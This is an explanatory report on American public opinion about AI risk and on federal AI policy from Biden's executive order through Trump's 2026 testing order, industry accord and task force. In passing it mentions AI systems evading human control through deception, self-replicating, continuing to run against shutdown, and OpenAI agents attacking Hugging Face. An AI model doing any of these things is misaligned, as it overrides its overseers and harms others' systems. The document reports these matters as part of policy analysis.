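Findings on race vary with the risk studied. An earlier study discussed by Palm and colleagues found that Black Americans were more concerned than white Americans that AI would worsen discrimination based on health risks. Another found no racial difference in trust in predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime, or in willingness to pay taxes for it.

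Religious belief has no consistent effect either. Palm and colleagues cite one study in which strongly religious Polish students were more fearful of AI, and another in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI system's recommendations. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed the public and AI researchers about systems that might have experiences of their own. Religious members of the public were more supportive of regulating or banning such systems, while more religious researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage them. Right-leaning members of the public were less supportive of regulating them now. None of these questions concerned extinction, and people may object to building conscious machines for reasons unrelated to danger.

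Palm and colleagues found that trust in science was among the main correlates of concern about AI, along with experience of using AI and a preference for caution over unrestricted innovation. They measured trust by asking whether science solves problems or replaces them with new ones. Earlier researchers had instead asked whether people trusted AI scientists to act responsibly, and found that those who did were more likely to support developing AI. The two results suggest a similar conclusion, but trusting science is different from trusting the people who build AI.

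Trust in government barely affects whether people want AI regulated, but it does affect who they think should regulate it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who trusted their government were more inclined to want it, rather than technology firms, in charge of regulation. In the United States, this trust seems to change with who is president.

Occupation made no significant difference to support for regulation in the seven-country survey, although economic insecurity seems the obvious reason to fear AI. That may be because people in secure jobs worry about others, or because broad categories such as "manual" and "professional" are poor measures of exposure to AI. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* takes a more precise approach in Britain by comparing people's own expectations with experts' ratings of their occupations. It measures expected opportunities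 separately from expected risks because the two may affect politics differently.

Attitudes to hierarchy are harder to separate from ideology. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022). They found that egalitarianism, individualism, dislike of risk and skepticism about technology were important influences on views of AI. Egalitarianism and individualism are central to cultural cognition theory, which holds that people judge a risk partly by what it implies for the kind of society they prefer. The survey predates ChatGPT and most of the public argument about whether AI could cause human extinction.

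Populist and conspiratorial attitudes could plausibly make a person more or less worried about AI. Someone who thinks a corrupt elite runs the country might fear AI because that elite builds it, or dismiss warnings about extinction because members of the same elite issue them. Neither Palm and colleagues nor Lundgren and Tallberg included these attitudes in their models, so some of what they attribute to trust or education may be due to populism.

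### Who fears extinction?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked AI researchers directly about extinction. The median probability they gave was 5% in both universities and industry. It was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, twice that of researchers who had studied in North America or Europe.

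Researchers who had thought more, or had studied in Asia, gave higher probabilities to both extinction and an "extremely good" outcome from human-level AI than those who had thought less or had studied in North America. They may expect AI to be more powerful, for better or worse. General worry follows a different pattern, in which familiarity with AI usually goes with lower perceived risk.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found no difference between academics and others in an audience at Harvard, but only 25 academics and 64 others took part. Participants' average estimate of the risk was already 50.5% before the event, so the people who chose to attend were unusual.

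Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments instead of personal characteristics. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the reasoning behind them, from interviews on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for where their arguments first diverged.

| Source of disagreement | Extinction | Jobs |
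|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether anyone could recover from a catastrophic failure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate many jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will spread without government help and how much society owes the people who lose out.

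If voters' disagreements are like these, evidence about AI's behavior could change minds across party lines. But podcast guests are mostly experts and prominent people, and the study did not record their parties. The models might also have misread some arguments. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments. That suggests the extraction was mostly accurate, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements.

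### What the designs cannot show about cause

A survey taken at one time cannot establish whether a person's view of AI or their party preference came first. Someone who expects AI to replace workers might favor a party because it promises to protect jobs, or might have adopted that expectation from the party's leaders. Dolan writes that voters tend to take their leaders' views on new technologies. That may well be true, but a single survey from November 2023 could not show it.

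The experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* establishes cause for only one question. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the proposals, so they can say that promising safety caused people to choose a proposal more often. People who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly, but the experiment did not vary how worried people were, so a cautious temperament could have produced both attitudes.

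Surveying the same people twice helps if there is a similar group to compare them with. The Harvard audience's average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% during the event. Without a comparison group that didn't attend, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from answering the question again in a room of worried people.

Fixed characteristics do little to explain sudden changes in opinion. Concern about losing jobs to AI peaked sharply in Latin America in 2018 and then stabilized, according to *Will AI Take My Job?*, and the region's mix of men and women cannot have caused that. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a project to survey 2,000 Americans in each of four waves over 18 months. If each wave interviews new people, the project will show how national opinion changes,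 but only repeated interviews with the same people could show whether their beliefs about AI changed before their politics did.

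## What did the Biden administration and progressives mean by AI risk?

The Biden administration counted discrimination, lost jobs, corporate power and weapons of mass destruction as AI risks, and President Biden covered all four in one executive order in October 2023. Progressives outside government mostly worried about discrimination, jobs and corporate power. In 2026 Bernie Sanders and several House progressives began campaigning against catastrophic risk as well. Other Democrats disagree with them, some because they want the industry to build faster.

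### From the Blueprint to the Safety Institute

The White House's nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from October 2022, lists five protections people should have when software makes decisions about them: systems that work safely, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, control over their data, notice that a system is in use, and a human to appeal to. It focuses on programs that screen tenants, rank job applicants or assess patients. It uses "safe" in the ordinary sense of a product that works properly for the people it affects.

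By July 2023 officials were also asking companies about more unusual dangers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test new models before release. They would test for bias, but also for whether a model could help with biological weapons or hacking, or make copies of itself. The promises were voluntary, and there was no penalty specifically for breaking them.

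Biden turned parts of them into requirements in *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. Two days later the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, which would develop tests for advanced models. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. It could not compel a company to hand over a model, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

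### How Executive Order 14110 worked

The order's central term is "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that is, or could easily be made, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A presidential order therefore included loss of control almost three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

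Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of such models report to the government their training plans, how they protected them, and who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy). Developers also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. Until NIST wrote testing guidelines, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

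Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. This 1950 law lets a president direct industry and demand information from it for national defense. Biden used it only to demand information. The reporting rule gave officials no power to stop a model's release, even if the company reported that the model had helped testers design a pathogen.

The order used computing power to decide who had to report, because a developer can estimate that before training begins, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. The threshold was $10^{26}$ operations in total. A common approximation for the computation needed to train a language model is

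$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly a fifth of the threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could theoretically perform $10^{20}$ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the training threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in $10^{26}/10^{20}=10^6$ seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient, so a month is more realistic. The cluster threshold therefore covered facilities that could complete a reportable training run within weeks.

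Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a threshold a thousand times lower, at $10^{23}$ operations, because a small specialized model could still be dangerous. Computing power is therefore a crude measure of risk. More efficient training methods could also let a later model match a reportable one while staying under the threshold. Biden allowed for this by telling the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly.

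### What the order's breadth gained and cost

The opening paragraph of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, displaced workers, stifled competition and threats to national security, but not extinction. Later sections address each of the listed risks, some much more forcefully than others.

| Concern | What the order did | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Made developers above the threshold report training plans, security measures and test results | A duty on companies |
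| Civil rights | Called for a report on AI in sentencing, bail and policing, and guidance on tenant screening and on hiring by federal contractors | Instructions to agencies, mostly about enforcing existing law |
| Labor | Called for reports on job losses and support for displaced workers, and best practices for employers | Reports and guidance |
| Competition | Told agencies to promote competition, and encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers | Partly a request to an independent agency |

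The order's breadth gave many groups a reason to support it without having to agree on whether bias or bioweapons mattered more. A union official could point to the line giving workers a "seat at the table, including through collective bargaining", and a biosecurity specialist could point to the test reports. The order also had agencies work on AI in fields they already knew, such as housing, health care and criminal justice.

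One drawback was that the order's long list of concerns hid how unevenly it treated them. It spent many pages on civil-rights groups' concerns but gave companies few new duties to address them. Another was that every part of the policy depended on one document. The U.S. Code notes that President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. That removed the legal basis for reporting bioweapons tests, along with the passages on equity and collective bargaining. A narrower order might have been easier for a Republican president to keep, but he could still have revoked it, and only a law passed by Congress would have been more secure.

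### Labor: who decides how AI is used at work?

Unions argue that AI's effect on workers depends on who controls it. An employer can use the same software to take over the dullest part of a job, monitor the worker constantly, or eliminate the job. Unions therefore see collective bargaining as the main remedy. The AFL-CIO's Workers First Initiative on AI, from October 2025, calls for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and a say for workers in how AI is developed.

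Some unions have already won contract terms. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), which Sanders's staff wrote for the Democratic side of the Senate HELP Committee, gives several examples. Dockworkers have negotiated protections against replacement by automation. Microsoft's game company ZeniMax agreed with its testers' union to use AI to make workers more productive without harming them. But by the staff's figures, only 9% of American workers belong to a union, so bargaining would leave most people unprotected unless union membership grew considerably.

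The report is better known for estimating that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years, nearly two-thirds of the roughly 150 million jobs the government counted for 2023. Axios rounded the figure up in its headline, *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025).

The staff began with a federal database that breaks occupations into tasks. They took 15,638 tasks from 774 occupations and asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether AI, including automated machines, could do each one within ten years. For every task the model chose one of four ratings: not automatable, automatable with a human involved, partly automatable, or fully automatable. The staff gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones, turned the result into a percentage of workers displaced, and multiplied that by the number of people in the occupation.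 In symbols,

$$\text{jobs lost}=\sum_o E_o\,f(s_o),\qquad s_o=\frac{\sum_{t} w_t r_t}{\sum_{t} w_t}$$

where $E_o$ is employment in occupation $o$, $r_t$ is the rating of task $t$, and $w_t$ is 2 for a core task and 1 for a supplemental one. The function $f$ converts the score into a share of workers displaced. The staff's description of the method does not give the form of $f$ or the numbers behind the four ratings.

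The weakest step in the estimate is the conversion from tasks to jobs. It assumes that 40% of registered nurses, or 1.3 million people, would lose their jobs. If software wrote up all their notes, a hospital might employ fewer nurses, but it might also keep them and treat more patients. The calculation leaves out the possibility of treating more patients, along with new jobs elsewhere and the cost of the machines. The staff also cite OpenAI researchers who found that large language models could affect more than half the tasks in 46% of jobs, but workers in those jobs may get help with their tasks rather than be replaced.

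The ratings are GPT-4.1's guesses about the next decade, so the result shows which tasks the language model rated as automatable, weighted by employment, and is a poor forecast of unemployment. The staff acknowledged "the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and called the result one potential future. Fast Company (2025) called the number "provocative and contestable".

Most of Sanders's remedies don't depend on the 97 million figure. His report calls for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and a rule that workers elect at least 45% of the directors of large corporations. It also proposes repealing the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 law that restricts unions. People could support all of these without believing the figure, and some who believe it could prefer retraining.

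### Civil rights: existing laws, new software

Civil-rights groups argue that software can repeat old discrimination at greater scale, and that its victims may never find out. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In lending or hiring, a model trained on unfair past decisions can learn to repeat them, even without data on race, because postcodes and schools often reveal it.

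The Blueprint best states their remedy, which is to test for unequal results, tell people when software is being used to evaluate them, and let them appeal to a human. American employment law already gives officials a test for unequal results. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. If a program that screens job applications passes 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6, and the employer would have to explain the disparity.

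Biden's order applied this approach to hiring, policing and credit. For example, it asked housing-finance and consumer regulators to consider making lenders check their underwriting models for bias. It also told officials planning to automate public benefits to let people appeal denials to a human reviewer.

This argument does not depend on predicting how powerful AI will become, because the harms are measurable and most of the laws already exist. But it does not address catastrophic risk, since a system could treat every group equally and still help someone build a weapon.

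### Anti-monopoly: concentrated power and public money

Anti-monopoly progressives worry first about who owns AI. Developers need chips, cloud computing and data, and a few companies control much of the supply. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued in a May 2023 essay, *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, that this control could let today's dominant companies extend their power, and that competition and consumer laws already applied to AI. In January 2024 her agency ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a broader case against concentrated power in the tech industry in its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power*.

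Antitrust enforcement can conflict with efforts to prevent a catastrophe. If it creates more frontier developers, regulators have more companies to watch and each company has more rivals to beat. Anti-monopoly writers would answer that a few giant companies can capture their regulators, which weakens any safety rule. Both sides face a tradeoff because the number of companies affects both how hard they race and how much political power each one has.

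Since late 2025, the argument has moved to whether taxpayers would rescue AI companies in a crash. *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, cites OpenAI's commitment to spend nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years and its finance chief's suggestion of a federal "backstop" for chip financing. Warren called this "privatizing profits and socializing losses".

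Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* describes a House resolution by Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee. The resolution compares AI companies' opaque debts to the borrowing that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, and urges Congress to help harmed Americans instead of failing companies. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reports that Casar and Waters introduced it on October 29, 2026, with 11 other House Democrats, and that Senator Adam Schiff of California planned a Senate version.

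The resolution isn't binding, and even a law could not stop a later Congress from changing its mind. In a crash, legislators would be under great pressure to help the pension funds and banks that had lent to AI companies. But a pledge could still make lenders more careful.

Some progressives say the government has already begun bailing out AI companies. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists tax credits, government purchases, and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centers. But the institute defines a bailout as support to prevent a collapse, and most of these measures subsidize an industry that was still expanding. "Subsidy" therefore seems a more accurate word, though progressives can object to subsidies too.

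### Sanders turns to catastrophic risk

Sanders's 2025 report is about jobs, wages and ownership. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a national pause on building AI data centers, which they presented as a way to protect humanity as well as workers. The draft U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out".

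The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading any data center that develops or runs AI models "at scale". It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. The pause would end only after Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job displacement and share the industry's wealth. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the climate or take subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs and win the consent of affected communities.

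The bill is as broad as Biden's order, but its breadth adds conditions for ending the pause. Even if Congress passed a good law on dangerous models, the pause would continue until it had also settled electricity prices and union labor. Meanwhile, companies could keep training models in the data centers they already had. The bill does address companies moving abroad, by banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

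In September 2026 Sanders went further and proposed regulating the models directly. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, announced legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

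The bill depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test is so broad that companies and regulators could argue over whether existing models already meet it. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes more specific criteria in the bill as introduced, such as whether a system can speed up AI research, break into secured systems or keep running when a human tries to shut it down. An agency could test for those abilities much more easily.

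The Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that employees at leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. It also says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

Sanders opposes letting "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" decide humanity's future, much as he opposes letting them decide who keeps a job. Blaming them makes catastrophic risk easier to explain to progressive voters, but it can leave out the danger that a publicly owned laboratory could also lose control of a superintelligent system if nobody knows how to control one.

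His other proposals don't all fit together. In June he introduced a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies' stock, payable in shares, according to The Next Web (2026). Newsday reports that Sanders expected the resulting public fund to be worth about $7 trillion, and that an independent commission would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. Those votes could restrain a reckless company, but the fund would also make the public a major shareholder in the industry, so a pause or a crash would reduce the public's wealth.

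### Democrats who want to build

Biden wanted more AI development in the United States and more oversight of it. His 2023 order aimed to attract foreign AI experts and give researchers access to computing power. On January 14, 2025, less than a week before he left office, he signed another order offering federal land for large AI data centers and the clean power to run them.

Pro-growth Democrats argue that AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and bring investment, and that the country will lose much of this if building is too slow or difficult. They would let companies build, but make them pay for the damage they cause. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has proposed that AI companies help pay for upgrades to the power grid and support for displaced workers. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio would make data centers cover the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. Senator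 Mark Warner of Virginia wants NIST to lead the testing of AI models, but also wants to guarantee verified AI agents access to major online platforms.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act divided these Democrats from the left after the midterms. It would change the rules for approving energy projects and protect other electricity customers from the costs of powering data centers. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on November 9, 2026, which required roughly 20 votes from the Democratic side. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that it would rescue AI companies without openly giving them money. Its Democratic supporters could reply that the country needs new power lines whether or not AI companies prosper.

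Some Democrats also oppose Sanders's proposals on principle. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania said the plan for public ownership sounded "communist", according to *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms* (Chalfant, 2026). Others prefer milder safety rules. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey co-sponsored a bill for voluntary guidelines on AI agents, and Representative Ted Lieu of California wants developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down.

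Democrats who support AI safety aren't necessarily on the party's left. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that a super PAC in the Public First network, which has ties to Anthropic and favors stricter AI rules, spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina defeat a progressive challenger.

Faster construction could leave less time to learn how to control advanced AI, so pro-growth Democrats need either strong testing rules or good reason to think the danger is small. Warner's proposal includes testing, but one that covers only electricity bills doesn't address that danger.

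### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Many progressives distrusted the early warnings about extinction. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the harms of AI were already happening and came from the people and companies using it. On this view, speculation about a superintelligent machine draws attention away from people whom a program has wrongly denied a job or a loan. It also makes the companies' products seem almost godlike and helps the companies gain a say in writing the rules.

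Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every case, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence that worrying about one kind of risk doesn't make people worry less about the other, though years of campaigning might affect people differently than a few headlines.

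Safety advocates also reply that people can't wait for this harm to happen before making rules about it. Some measures help with both problems, since a regulator that can inspect a model for dangerous abilities could also inspect it for bias. Since the attack on Hugging Face, AI systems acting outside their developers' control have been a present harm as well as a future one.

The objection is stronger when it concerns officials' time and authority, which are limited. Biden's order required developers to report dangerous capabilities, while civil-rights groups mostly got guidance. But the Defense Production Act was much better suited to requiring those reports than to preventing discrimination, so the difference doesn't prove that concern about extinction had crowded out concern about discrimination. Congress passed no major law on either issue during Biden's presidency.

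## Why did federal policy turn to acceleration after 2024?

A small, wealthy group of technology investors and executives backed Donald Trump in 2024, and he already shared their dislike of regulation. He gave several of them jobs or regular access, revoked Biden's AI order and made speed the main aim of AI policy. In 2026, AI models became good enough at hacking to worry his security officials, and he accepted some government testing, as long as it was voluntary for companies.

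### Why some investors moved right

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm that invests in startups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published in July 2024, they called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups. They complained about crypto enforcement, blocked acquisitions, AI rules and a proposed tax on investment gains. Later that month they explained on their podcast why they were supporting Trump.

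They had a lot of money at stake in the crypto complaint. Their firm had raised more than $7 billion for crypto funds and had invested early in Coinbase, an exchange that the Securities and Exchange Commission sued in 2023. The commission dropped the case a month after Trump took office.

Venture firms also profit when a large company buys one of their startups, so Lina Khan's tougher merger reviews threatened their returns. But antitrust was a weak reason to choose Trump. JD Vance, his running mate, had praised Khan, and Trump's Federal Trade Commission chairman, Andrew Ferguson, kept the Biden administration's merger guidelines.

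Andreessen called the tax proposal the final straw. Biden wanted households worth more than $100 million to pay at least 25% on their income, including gains on shares they had not sold. A founder could owe tax on shares that later became worthless. However, the plan would have let people whose assets were mostly hard to sell defer payment, and Congress was unlikely to pass it. Biden had proposed versions of it since 2022, so the proposal doesn't explain why Andreessen switched in 2024.

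Andreessen said that Biden officials told him in the spring of 2024 not to fund AI startups, because the government would work with two or three big companies. Only the investors have publicly described those meetings. Biden's executive order on AI contained no such plan, and its reporting threshold was far above the size of model that most startups could afford to train.

Andreessen added a cultural grievance in a January 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. He described an old bargain in which entrepreneurs got rich, gave their money away, supported Democrats and were admired in return. He said Democrats had broken it and young employees had brought radical politics into the office. Elon Musk also blamed "woke" culture for his own turn to the right. These complaints may explain their anger, but many executives with similar employees did not back Trump.

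A 2017 survey of more than 600 technology founders and chief executives helps to weigh these accounts. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), by David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra, reports that most were Democrats who favored redistribution, including higher taxes on people like themselves. Only about a quarter wanted a government that did nothing beyond defense and policing. But their views on regulation and the power of labor unions were closer to those of Republican donors. Among Stanford students, computer science majors were likewise more hostile to regulation than biology majors. Few students had companies to protect, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

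Opposition to regulation therefore seems the best explanation, since it covers crypto, mergers and AI and was common among founders years before ChatGPT. The survey's main limitation is that it describes typical founders, while a few billionaires did most to change policy. Musk alone spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans. Most technology workers who donated still gave to Democrats, and Horowitz told his staff in October 2024 that he would also donate in support of Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent.

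### What Trump changed in 2025

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI and replace it with AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform committed Trump politically, though not legally, to repealing the order before he had said much about what should replace it.

In December 2024 Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had co-hosted a fundraiser for him in San Francisco, as his "AI and crypto czar". The job didn't require Senate approval, and Sacks could keep working at his investment firm. He had no power to issue rules, so his influence depended on access to Trump. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, joined the White House as an AI adviser.

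| Step | What it changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's order, January 20, 2025 | Ended the requirement to report training plans and safety tests | Companies' voluntary testing agreements |
| Executive Order 14179, January 23, 2025 | Told agencies to undo policies made under Biden's order that hindered AI, and staff to write an action plan | Existing laws on discrimination, fraud and product safety |
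| Vance's Paris speech, February 11, 2025 | Changed no law, but announced a new priority to other governments | Technical cooperation on testing |
| First renaming of the AI Safety Institute, June 2025 | Made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more attention to foreign models | Voluntary testing for cyber and weapons risks |
| AI Action Plan, July 23, 2025 | Set priorities for agencies; a separate order sped up permits for data centers | Congress's control over new laws |
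| Second renaming, by October 2026 | Made it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Its role in testing frontier models |

At the Paris summit, Vance said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He promised that AI would make workers more productive, not replace them. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. In November 2023, at the first of these summits, the United States had joined China and 26 other countries in warning of catastrophic harm from AI.

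The Action Plan was less hostile to safety work than Vance's speech. Trump had removed the requirement to report risks, but his officials still wanted to know about them, and the plan's more than 90 recommendations included research on controlling AI systems and better tests for dangerous abilities. Its three parts covered innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Background papers for a January 2026 hearing by the House Science Committee (2026) compared the plan with an earlier bipartisan report containing 89 recommendations. Many of the recommendations overlapped, including those on testing AI and giving researchers more computing power.

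The two renamings changed how officials described the testing center more than they changed its powers, and it could not force companies to cooperate under either new name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first renaming as a break with rules that he said had held innovators back. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* gives the second name and describes the center as part of the administration's plan for testing models before release.

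### The June 2026 order

The administration began drafting an executive order on AI testing after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited its release. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his post in late March, phoned Trump to object on the day of the planned signing. Trump canceled it a few hours before it was due to take place. An unnamed source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said Trump "just hates regulation" and dismissed the order as something wanted by "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

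The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI supported voluntary testing. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* cited unnamed sources who credited Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks with stopping the order. They had allies at the National Economic Council and on Vance's staff. Musk denied pressing for a delay, according to PYMNTS. Trump said he didn't want to endanger the country's lead over China.

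On June 2, 12 days after calling off the signing, Trump approved a weaker version. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft sought access to models 90 days before publication. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days of voluntary access before a developer releases the model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. Section 3(c) bars using that part of the order to create a mandatory license.

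Biden required companies to report their own test results but not to let the government test their models. Trump's order offers officials direct access to models, but companies can refuse. It focuses on cyberattacks, while Biden's order also covered biological weapons and loss of control. The law firm alert *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. That slightly overstates the change, because the renamed safety institute was already testing models by agreement.

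Ten days after the order, the administration reportedly used compulsion anyway. *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, says Lutnick's office cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models on national-security grounds. Anthropic could not check users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. If that account is right, companies could decline a test, but the government could still suddenly cut off their customers.

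### The accord and the task force

Pressure for AI rules increased after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for government guardrails, but in mid-September Trump rejected the idea in favor of what he called "tremendous self-regulation".

On September 29 he signed a one-page accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments:

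- Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems.
- Give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work.
- Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them.
- Have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Such checks could help if the auditors are competent and free to report bad news. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they use. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories did accept that turning the commitments into law later might make sense.

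On December 3 the signatories agreed to deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to hold their first board committee meetings by then.

Trump also told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official writing. The change could confuse readers, since safety researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The new name had little effect on policy. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes Marine Corps guidance that applies the new term to the same technologies and leaves the rules on security, privacy and responsible use unchanged.

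In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Ferguson, the Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (Associated Press, 2026).

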